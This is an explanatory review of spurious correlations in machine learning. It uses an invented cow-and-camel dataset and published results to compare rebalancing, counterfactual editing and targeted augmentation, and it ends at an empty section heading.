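# Counterfactual and targeted data augmentation against spurious correlations

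## Spurious correlations and the ways to change training data

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the correct label that holds in a model's training data but need not hold where people use the model. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) sent photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned the tag "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, the five most confident tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as "grass means cow", is called a shortcut.

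Some remedies for spurious correlations change how the model learns, for instance by altering the loss function. Others keep the learning algorithm and change the data by rebalancing existing examples, editing them, scrambling the suspect feature, or generating missing cases. Changing the data requires someone to know something about the task that the data does not contain, and what they must know varies considerably by method.

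### Cows, camels and four groups

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned this into a synthetic test problem in which the background matches the animal in 95, 97 or 99% of cases. A similar invented dataset, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, has 4,000 pictures of cows and 4,000 of camels. The background is either grass or sand, and it matches the animal in 95% of the pictures.

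The animal's shape is the core feature because it determines the correct label and keeps the same relation to the label everywhere. Many papers call this a robust, stable or invariant feature. The background is a nuisance feature because it could change without changing the correct label. A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the nuisance feature, so this dataset has four groups. The last two columns give the answers and accuracy of a model that uses only the background.

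| Group | Pictures | Answer from background alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 3,800 | cow | 100% |
| Camel on sand | 3,800 | camel | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 200 | camel | 0% |
| Camel on grass | 200 | cow | 0% |

The model gets 7,600 of 8,000 pictures right, an average accuracy of 95%. It would score about the same on new pictures drawn from the same mixture, and this is its in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source or mixture. The model would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, and zero on a set with every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is already zero on the original mixture. The average accuracy on any mixture of the same four groups can't fall below the worst-group accuracy.

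Real models fall between these extremes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on the worst group. On a second task, telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

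The pattern seen in those older networks persists. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) again found that models had consistently poor accuracy on minority groups after standard training, even though they often fitted the same groups perfectly in the training set. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar problem in agents trained with reinforcement learning to choose between tools. During training, factual questions came with a pair of answer tags and required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers appended the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

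### Why training settles on the background

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error on the training examples. This average doesn't distinguish core features from nuisance features, so the model can use any feature that lowers it. The 400 pictures that contradict the background rule are only a twentieth of the total, so they have little weight in the average.

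Suppose first that the animals are often blurred or far away, so that shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that these errors are independent of the background. Now consider a picture in which the shape suggests a cow but the ground is sand. This combination occurs in 4.5% of cow pictures (0.90 × 0.05) and 9.5% of camel pictures (0.10 × 0.95), so camel is the better guess by about two to one. To make the fewest errors on this data, which is the standard its developers set, a model should follow the background whenever the two cues conflict.

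*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature to match this situation, as one that during training carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but during deployment carries none. This definition covers the blurred animals but not a stranger case, in which the model relies on the background even though every shape is clear and the background adds no information.

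Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced that case with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. Of the 300 input dimensions, one encoded the label exactly, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger in scale, and the rest were noise. The trained model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

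The explanation depends on margins, meaning how far each example lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. When several rules fit the training data perfectly, this kind of training tends towards the one that gives every example a set minimum margin with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is large in scale, a small weight on it is enough to classify the majority correctly, and the model can fit the few exceptions one by one through their noise. In the case of pictures, the network uses grass and sand to classify 7,600 of them and memorizes the other 400 by incidental detail, which would explain why Sagawa and colleagues saw near-perfect training accuracy in a group that did badly at test time.

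*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training if the spurious one is frequent and has the stronger signal. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show that a maximum-margin classifier ignores the background if each of the four groups is reduced to a single clean point. They trace reliance on the spurious feature to geometric and statistical skews that the correlation induces in larger datasets. On their easy tasks, linear classifiers stopped relying on that feature once both skews were gone.

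Puli and colleagues conclude that developers should change the loss function. But their theorem assumes that exceptions to the spurious correlation make up less than a tenth of the training data, and rebalancing and augmentation raise that proportion.

In general, even a better algorithm could not tell from the 8,000 pictures that shape is the core feature, because the same files could equally be a dataset for telling grass from sand in which 5% of the labels are wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small demonstration with stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. Three rules solved the task, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels and one on location. The network learned location. A test set drawn at random from the same images could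 not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those images correctly.

A strong correlation with the label is not a reliable sign that a feature is genuine. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by how strongly they correlated with the label, and a substantial fraction of the top-ranked groups were mostly spurious. A better clue is how the correlation varies between data sources. For example, 80% of cows might appear on pasture in one country and 90% in another. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together removes this information.

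### The same problem in sentences

Much of the work on text uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In an example from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), the premise is "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the hypothesis is "Students are indoors". The label is entailment, since anyone in a lecture hall is indoors.

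In natural language inference, the core feature is the relation between the two sentences. A well-known nuisance feature is a negation word in the hypothesis. The crowd workers who wrote the standard datasets often produced a contradiction by inserting "no" or "never", so a model can guess "contradiction" from the word alone. Sagawa and colleagues split one such dataset into six groups, by its three labels and the presence or absence of negation. Entailment with negation, where that guess is wrong, made up only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

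### When is a correlation spurious?

In statistics, an association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of both things, and not from a causal path between them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest a similar causal test, which is to intervene on the feature and see whether the label still applies. For example, moving a cow from grass to a beach doesn't change its label. Grass and cows appear together in photographs because farmers keep cattle where grass grows and photographers find them there.

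Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a medical example. A classifier learns to diagnose a condition from patient notes pooled across hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting markers predict the diagnosis in the pooled data but are useless at a new hospital.

Most machine-learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers and found a causal understanding of spuriousness in 12. The term referred to correlations that fail to generalize to new data in 126 papers, and to features judged irrelevant to the task in 104.

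The causal and practical senses of "spurious" mostly pick out the same features, but a feature can be spurious in either sense without being spurious in the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so the link between them is causally spurious, yet it is stable enough to be worth using. Feder and colleagues mention the word "boring" in reviews, which counts more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They do not call it spurious despite this instability, because the word bears directly on the verdict.

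People disagree about whether habitat is a spurious feature. If a wildlife camera classifier is given a dim, blurred shape in a forest, the forest is spurious by the intervention test, since moving the animal elsewhere would not change its species. Sagawa and colleagues take this view of birds when they treat land and water as irrelevant by construction. But species live in some places and not others, and a biologist would use that knowledge to identify the blurred animal. A feature like this is useful context because it still has predictive value in new sources, even though it lies outside the object and differs between sources.

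Whether a model should use habitat to identify a species seems to depend on the task. Habitat helps in a routine count within a species' known range. In a survey meant to detect an invasive species outside its range, a model that relied on habitat would miss the animals the survey is meant to find. The background also contains details unrelated to habitat. A wildlife camera stays in one place, so the same rock appears in every picture it takes, and that rock may predict the species only at that site. Experiments can help separate habitat cues from site-specific ones, but a definition can't separate them in advance.

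### Four operations on the data

People can do four things to a training set: reweight or drop examples, edit them, randomize a feature, or generate new examples.

Editing a training example produces a counterfactual example, a copy in which one chosen factor changes and the rest stays the same. There are two kinds of edit. A label-flipping edit changes core features so that a different label becomes correct. For example, it replaces the cow with a camel and keeps the grass, or changes the hypothesis about the students to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. A training set of originals and their label-flipping edits is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). A label-preserving edit changes a nuisance feature without changing the correct label. For example, it puts the same cow on sand, or rewrites the hypothesis as "Students are not outdoors", which adds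 a negation but is still entailed.

On the invented dataset, the two forms produce the same group counts. One changes a cow on grass to a camel on grass, and the other changes it to a cow on sand. Both results belong to rare groups. Applying either edit to all 8,000 pictures and keeping the originals would give 4,000 pictures in each of the four groups, so the background would no longer predict the animal. However, the two edits require different knowledge.

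| Operation | Must someone name the nuisance feature? | Know its value for every example? | Know what makes a label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight or drop examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label-flipping edit | No | No | Yes |
| Label-preserving edit | Yes | No | Enough to leave it intact |
| Randomize a feature | Yes | No | Enough to leave it intact |
| Generate new examples | Yes, to ask for the rare group | No | Yes, to check the results |

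The label-flipping row differs from the others because the editor doesn't need to identify the spurious feature, and this accounts for much of the interest in CAD. An editor who turns a cow into a camel and changes nothing else breaks the label's link with the background and any other nuisance feature in the picture, even without noticing them. This depends on the editor changing nothing else. Feder and colleagues warn that editors told to avoid negation may fall into some other habit, which then becomes a new shortcut.

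A different difficulty with label-preserving edits is deciding what the nuisance feature includes. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as part of the locale, and two careful editors could disagree about that.

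Randomizing, unlike editing, doesn't require anyone to decide what each example should become. A program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, perhaps a different one each time the picture comes up in training. This is a targeted augmentation because it randomizes a chosen nuisance feature and preserves the features useful for prediction. Generic augmentation, such as random crops and color shifts, doesn't target a particular shortcut and requires none of the knowledge in the table, though it may weaken a shortcut by luck. Beery and colleagues used random crops, flips and color distortion in all their 2018 experiments with wildlife cameras, and the classifier's error was still 41% at new locations, compared with 19% at the locations it had trained on.

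## Rebalancing the examples already collected

Among the 8,000 pictures of cows and camels, 400 already contradict the background rule. Rebalancing gives those 400 as much influence on training as the other 7,600, without editing or creating any pictures.

Subsampling discards pictures at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Here that leaves 200 in each of the four groups, or 800 of the 8,000. Oversampling keeps every picture and repeats the rare ones. Here each rare picture appears 19 times, so that its group matches the 3,800 in a common group. Reweighting multiplies each picture's loss by a number that depends on the size of its group. If the weights add up to 8,000, each group gets 2,000, so a cow on grass has a weight of 2,000/3,800, or about 0.53, and a cow on sand has a weight of 2,000/200, or 10. Many training programs get the same effect by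 drawing rare pictures more often for each batch. After any of these changes, a model that uses only the background does no better than chance on the training data.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested subsampling and reweighting on four datasets: Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs, the sentence pairs with negation words, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. They also tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which changes the learning objective to give more weight to the groups with the highest loss as training proceeds.

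| Method | Group labels for training? | Worst-group accuracy, mean of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% |
| Subsample by class | No | 69.6% |
| Reweight by class | No | 76.2% |
| Reweight by group | Yes | 78.4% |
| Subsample by group | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Subsampling by group came within two points of group DRO and took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. But every method in the table, including standard training, used group labels in the validation set (held-out data) to choose settings and decide when to stop. When the researchers used average accuracy for these choices instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Selection using group labels may also explain why standard training reached 79.7% on the worst group of celebrity photographs, compared with 41.1% in the earlier experiment.

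Balancing by class helps only when the classes differ in size and that difference is linked to the spurious correlation. It would not help with the cows and camels, which already have 4,000 examples each.

Rebalancing helped much less on the sentence pairs. Reweighting and subsampling by group reached 69.6% and 68.9%, barely above the 67.6% of standard training, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so the correlation is mild. Equalizing the six groups by subsampling also cuts the training set from 206,175 pairs to 9,126, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing so much data cancelled the benefit.

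### A second cue and a third

Suppose the pictures contain another cue, the time of day. Photographers took 95% of the cow pictures in daylight and 95% of the camel pictures at dusk, and for each animal the time of day is independent of the background. Only 5% of 5% of the 4,000 cow pictures, or 10 pictures, show a cow on sand at dusk. There are now eight groups, so the largest subset with equal groups contains 80 pictures. A third cue of the same kind would reduce the expected size of the rarest group to half a picture.

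| Cues | Groups | Expected pictures in the rarest group | Subset with equal groups | Subset with equal numbers of cows and camels in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | usually none | about 115 |

The last column shows a looser form of balance, in which cows and camels are equally common within each setting, such as sand at dusk, but some settings can be rarer than others. This is enough to stop the cues from predicting the animal. It saves many pictures when there are two cues, but most of the saving is gone with three. It also leaves the model with only ten cows on sand at dusk to learn from.

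Reweighting keeps all the pictures but has the same difficulty. With two cues and all groups weighted equally, each of those ten cows gets a weight of 100, so ten photographs account for an eighth of the total weight. Developers could collect more data from the same source, but with three cues they would need about 3.2 million pictures to expect 200 in the rarest group. They can also fill empty groups with synthetic images, but they have to check what the generator produces.

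Rebalancing also requires a label for every cue on every picture. If the developers know only about the background and balance that, daylight still predicts "cow" 95% of the time in their 800 pictures. Experiments with two cues have measured how models respond in this situation.

Losing data can matter even when there is only one spurious cue. *When More is Less* (2023) describes models trained on medical data from two hospitals where a disease was more common at one than at the other, so features that identified the hospital also predicted the diagnosis. Equalizing the prevalence often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. It helped more consistently when the researchers kept the training set the same size, which suggests that some of the failures came from having fewer examples.

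### Why a large network can defeat the weights

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* why reweighting fails in overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training example. Training tends to give every example the same minimum margin, whether a picture has a weight of 10 or 0.53. For logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, training with and without the weights leads to the same classifier. Oversampling has the same limitation, since a second copy of a picture adds no new margin requirement.

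Which rule such a model learns depends on how many exceptions to each rule it has to memorize. In the version of the dataset with blurred animals, where shape alone is right 90% of the time, the background rule has 400 exceptions and the shape rule has 800, so the background rule needs less memorization. Reweighting the examples doesn't change these counts, but subsampling does. In the balanced set of 800 examples, the background rule still has 400 exceptions, but the shape rule has only about 80.

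Experiments on the celebrity photographs are consistent with this account. With reweighting, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%, so discarding most of the data did not noticeably raise the average error.

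*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason that applies when extreme values are fairly common in the data. A larger group is likely to contain more extreme examples, and these can shift the boundary of a maximum-margin classifier so that it makes more errors on the smaller group. Equalizing the group sizes reduces that effect.

Reweighting can still work if training stops before the model has memorized the rare examples, or if a penalty keeps the model's parameters small. When Idrissi and colleagues removed these restraints, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling. They point out that brief reweighted training resembles subsampling, because the model sees the rare examples repeatedly before it has seen all the common ones.

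*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports striking differences in worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning pretrained networks, depending on how the researchers balanced the classes. A mixture of two balancing techniques could do better than either alone. The groups also differed in how widely their features spread along the main directions of variation. Equal counts don't remove this difference, which may explain some of the gap that remains after balancing.

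### Retraining only the last layer

A balanced subset of 800 pictures is small for training a whole image network, but it may be enough to train the last layer, which combines the features computed by earlier layers into a prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this idea in a method called deep feature reweighting. Developers first train the network normally on all the data, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a small set with equally sized groups. The method assumes that standard training already produces good features for the animal's shape and only gives too much weight to background features.

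*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* contains a recent comparison on four image datasets. In the colored-digit dataset, color matches the label in 99.5% of training examples. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, balanced by class | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
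| Standard training, balanced by group | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

Last-layer retraining performs best on two datasets, but training the whole network on balanced groups works better on the digits. On MetaShift, the methods differ by less than the variation between runs. Small differences on Waterbirds and the digits also mean little, because the group DRO and last-layer figures for those datasets come from earlier publications.

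The assumption about good features may not hold outside such benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Once a network has learned a spurious pattern, deleting the examples that contain it may also do little to help. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data in which a few examples contained a spurious pattern, then deleted those examples and trained for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

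### Should any single word predict the label?

In text, every word in the vocabulary is a possible cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose in *Competency Problems* that in tasks meant to test language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels, a text containing any given word should be equally likely to have either one. Film reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

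They model biased data collection as a person who rejects some examples that combine a given word with one of the labels. If the person rejects each such example with probability *r*, the other label's share among examples with that word rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*). Rejecting half of the negative uses of "amazing" would make two-thirds of the remaining ones positive. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

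Gardner and colleagues found such correlations for many words in a large natural language inference dataset, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to". An earlier method had classed a subset of the examples as ambiguous, and this subset was known to produce better generalization. They found that it had far fewer of these correlations than a random sample of the same size.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that balancing single words is not enough. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so single words are balanced. But a model can still memorize the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but it would also leave nothing to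 learn in this dataset. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves no signal.

Their other objection is that some of these correlations are knowledge a model should have. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A model trained on data balanced to remove this correlation would have no such default.

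Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, so the two sides disagree partly about what the data is for. As the argument about word combinations shows, balancing has to stop somewhere, and where it stops depends on which features count as core. That argument is weaker against balancing one named cue, such as negation. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves grant that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization.

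### Rebalancing without group labels

Labels for the nuisance feature are often unavailable. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that without extra knowledge, for every learning algorithm there is a task on which it does no better than chance, even though a rule with 90% accuracy exists.

Just Train Twice, a popular method, trains a model briefly, assumes that the examples the model gets wrong are the ones that contradict the shortcut, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, lower than simple reweighting by class.

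Puli and colleagues use their knowledge of the core feature, which here is the animal's shape. They cut each photograph into small tiles and shuffle them, which destroys the shape but leaves plenty of grass or sand. A nuisance-only model, trained on the shuffled pictures, can do better than chance only by using the features that remain. Each original picture is then weighted by the frequency of its label divided by the probability this model assigns to that label. For a cow on grass the weight would be 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and for a cow on sand 0.5/0.05, or 10. These are the same weights that group balancing gives, but computing them requires no background labels.

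One test used a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training birds had the usual background and 90% of the test birds had the opposite one. Accuracy was 68.0% with standard training, 86.9% with shuffled tiles and 87.2% with true background labels. Another test involved detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays, with most positive and healthy cases coming from different sources. Masking the center of the image, where the heart is, raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.7%, compared with 81.7% when the source was known. The natural language inference tests either shuffled groups of words or hid the premise. Shuffling worked better on a test set aimed at word overlap, because hiding the premise leaves no overlap for the nuisance-only model to use.

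The method depends on a corruption that removes the core feature and little else. If fur color remains after the shuffling, for instance, the weights will discourage the final model from using it. Puli and colleagues chose their settings on validation data they had balanced or labeled using knowledge of the nuisance, or on examples from the target test's training set, so they still needed some outside knowledge.

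Pruning removes examples according to a score. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few examples with an easy spurious feature and a difficult core feature can make a model rely on the spurious one. In the cow example, these would be images of blurred cows on grass. Their method prunes the training data to break the correlation, and they report state-of-the-art results even on benchmarks where the spurious feature is identifiable.

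Pruning methods designed to discard redundant data, rather than to reduce bias, can produce highly biased classifiers, as Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) showed in *DROP*. *Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* attributes this to the usual difficulty scores, which depend on a model's loss and so mostly reflect whether the background fits the label. On the colored digits, training on a tenth of the data, chosen evenly across the range of one such score, gave a worst-group accuracy of 1.7%, about the same as training on a random tenth.

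*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* therefore scores the two kinds of feature separately. A biased model trains mainly on the easiest examples, so that it learns the spurious feature, and a second model learns what the first misses. The algorithm gives priority to examples that are hard for the biased model, then fills the remaining places according to how difficult the core feature is. With a tenth of the data and no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on the digits, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. Sampling a tenth evenly by group gave 92.7%, 71.7%, 70.1% and 84.0%. These results are strong, but the method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. If the animal's shape were easier to learn than the background, the biased model would learn shape, and the algorithm would give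 priority to the wrong examples.

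## Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Rebalancing can use only existing photos of cows on sand, but image editing can put any cow on sand. In causal inference terms, editing imitates an intervention, while rebalancing selects examples.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes, whereas selecting examples by the variable's value leaves that dependence in place. In the invented dataset, selecting the pictures with sand gives 200 cows and 3,800 camels, so P(cow | sand) is 0.05. Moving all 8,000 animals onto sand would give 4,000 of each, so P(cow | do(sand)) is 0.5, where "do" means that someone set the value.

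Reweighting can also bring the proportion to one half, by counting the same 200 cows more heavily. If most of them belong to a small coastal breed, cows on sand will be mostly small in the reweighted data. An intervention would put the pasture cows on sand too. But each photograph shows an animal on only one background, and Feder and colleagues describe counterfactual examples as a way to fill in this kind of missing data. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) derives better error bounds for accurate counterfactual examples than for reweighting, in a setting where the developers know the nuisance feature.

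### Which features an edit may touch

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) describes the cows and camels with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A hidden common cause, such as the country where the picture was taken, influences both the landscape and the animal. The landscape is the domain, meaning the source or setting of the data, and it determines some high-level features, such as ground color and texture. The animal is the label, and it determines other features, such as the animal's shape. Together the two sets of features produce the pixels.

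In this graph, ground color predicts the animal only because both depend on the country. Intervening on the landscape, for example by moving a cow to a desert, would remove the arrow from country to landscape and, with it, the association. Intervening one step later, on the color and texture, would also remove the association, but it would require physically changing the ground, for example by spreading sand over a pasture.

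A transformation of the finished picture can stand in for these interventions if it acts only on features that the domain causes and leaves alone those that the label causes. Ilse and colleagues call the exact condition intervention-augmentation equivariance:

aug(*f*(*h*<sub>d</sub>, *h*<sub>y</sub>)) = *f*(do(*h*<sub>d</sub>), *h*<sub>y</sub>)

Here *f* is the process that turns features into a picture, *h*<sub>d</sub> stands for the features caused by the domain, and *h*<sub>y</sub> for those caused by the label. Editing the picture must give the same result as changing *h*<sub>d</sub> before taking the picture. Rotating a scanned digit meets this condition, since turning the paper before scanning would produce the same image. Pasting a cow onto sand meets it only approximately, because grass may have hidden the hooves in the original picture, while a picture of a real cow on sand would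 show them.

Ilse and colleagues say the new values should be random, because setting every picture to the same value requires estimating each picture's original value. They cite a comparison on tissue images from nine laboratories, which stain their samples differently, where random color changes worked better than trying to convert all the images to one standard color.

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) treat augmentation as a soft intervention, which modifies the mechanism producing the input. If the true relation between input and outcome does not depend on what the transformation changes, the augmented data have the same distribution as data from a system with the modified mechanism. For a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, they prove that such augmentation never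 increases confounding bias, the error that hidden common causes introduce into an estimated effect. It reduces the bias only if it changes features that carry the spurious association.

They also tested the idea on a physical device with a known hidden cause. A laptop displayed small images while a light sensor recorded a voltage. The hidden cause controlled two lamps, one affecting the camera that captured the images and the other affecting the sensor. Adding random noise to the images brought the estimated effect closer to the true one than standard training did. They kept the number of training examples fixed, so the gain did not come from more data.

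### Selecting transformations with a domain classifier

Developers often don't know which transformations match the differences between their domains. Ilse and colleagues propose a rule for choosing from a list of ten common transformations, such as rotation, shear and changes of hue. For each one, they train a classifier to predict the domain from pictures altered in that way, then measure its accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. They choose the transformation that gives the lowest accuracy, along with any others whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. If a classifier can no longer predict a picture's domain, the transformation has presumably destroyed the features that the domain caused.

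The rule was tested on three datasets. The first contained handwritten digits, with a separate domain for each rotation of 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The second contained red and green digits in two classes. Color matched the label for 80% of the digits in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The third, PACS, contained photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The figures are accuracies on domains left out of training.

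| Dataset | Transformations selected | Standard training | With selected transformations | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Red and green digits | Hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The result on red and green digits is close to the best possible. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly by shape would score 75%. On two of the datasets, using all ten transformations gave worse results than using none.

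The gains are large, but they are stronger evidence for the selected transformations than for the selection rule. The rule clearly worked on the rotated digits, where rotation reduced the domain classifier's accuracy to 65% and every other transformation left it at 89% or more. On PACS, all ten accuracies lay between 96.0% and 97.0%, and the rule selected brightness at 96.46% but not horizontal flipping at 96.54%.

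On the red and green digits, all ten accuracies were within half a point of 50%. The two training domains differ only in how often color matches the label, so a single picture reveals almost nothing about its domain, and even an ideal classifier would identify the domain correctly only about 52.5% of the time. Yet color strongly predicts the label in both domains, so hiding a picture's domain does not necessarily break the shortcut. The choice of hue here looks like it was mostly luck.

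The rule also doesn't check whether a transformation preserves the core features. Turning every picture black would stop any domain classifier from telling the domains apart, and Ilse and colleagues had to set the strength of each transformation by hand to avoid such extremes. Some damage to core features may still be tolerable. In a synthetic test with five features caused by the domain and five caused by the label, adding noise to all five domain features worked as well as removing them. Adding noise to label features increased the error, but it stayed lower than with no augmentation as long as the noise also covered at least three domain features.

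### Four steps and their hard cases

The case for augmentation as an intervention can be written as four steps:

1. The edited feature does not affect the label.
2. The edit changes nothing else.
3. The new values are independent of the label.
4. The learner therefore has no reason to use the feature.

Feder, Wald and colleagues formalize this idea for medical notes, where a doctor's or nurse's writing style may predict the diagnosis because certain caregivers see certain patients. If developers had the exact version of every note that each caregiver would have written, the expected loss on this enlarged dataset would equal the loss in a world where caregiver and diagnosis were unrelated and every caregiver was equally common. The best classifier for that world also has the highest possible worst-case accuracy across all worlds that differ only in how caregivers and diagnoses are related.

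It can be hard to judge whether a feature affects the label. Akbar and colleagues give rotating cat and dog pictures as an example of a change that does not affect the true label. But Ilse and colleagues report that random rotation, applied alone, was one of the transformations that drastically reduced accuracy on PACS. A rotated horse is still a horse, but horses, houses and people are usually upright, and the model had been using this. In their graph, an upright posture is arguably one of the features that the label causes. This does not contradict the theorem that augmentation does no harm, which concerns a linear model with unlimited data, not a network fine-tuned on a few thousand pictures. In practice, however, an edit that leaves the label correct can still remove information the model needs to predict it, and randomizing habitat can do the same if habitat is useful context.

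It is hard to edit one attribute of a text without changing anything else. Feder, Wald and colleagues imagine a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A program that learns to imitate this caregiver's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and add invented readings to other patients' notes. The edited notes then contain false medical information but keep their original diagnoses.

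Editing images can also create a new shortcut. Suppose developers edit only the 3,800 cows on grass because they lack pictures of cows on sand. If the program that cuts out the cows leaves a faint outline, every picture with an outline shows a cow. Editing the camels in the same way would make the outline uninformative.

Later processing can make the new values correlate with the label again. Suppose a program gives every animal a random background, and a quality filter then rejects half of the cows on sand and half of the camels on grass because they look implausible. Of the 6,000 pictures that remain, two-thirds have the expected background. Taking each new background from another picture of the same kind of animal would be worse, since it would preserve the original 95% agreement between animal and background.

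If the original pictures stay in the training set, the background usually still helps predict the label. Even when it doesn't, the learner may come to rely more on another shortcut, such as daylight.

### Replacing, adding and flipping

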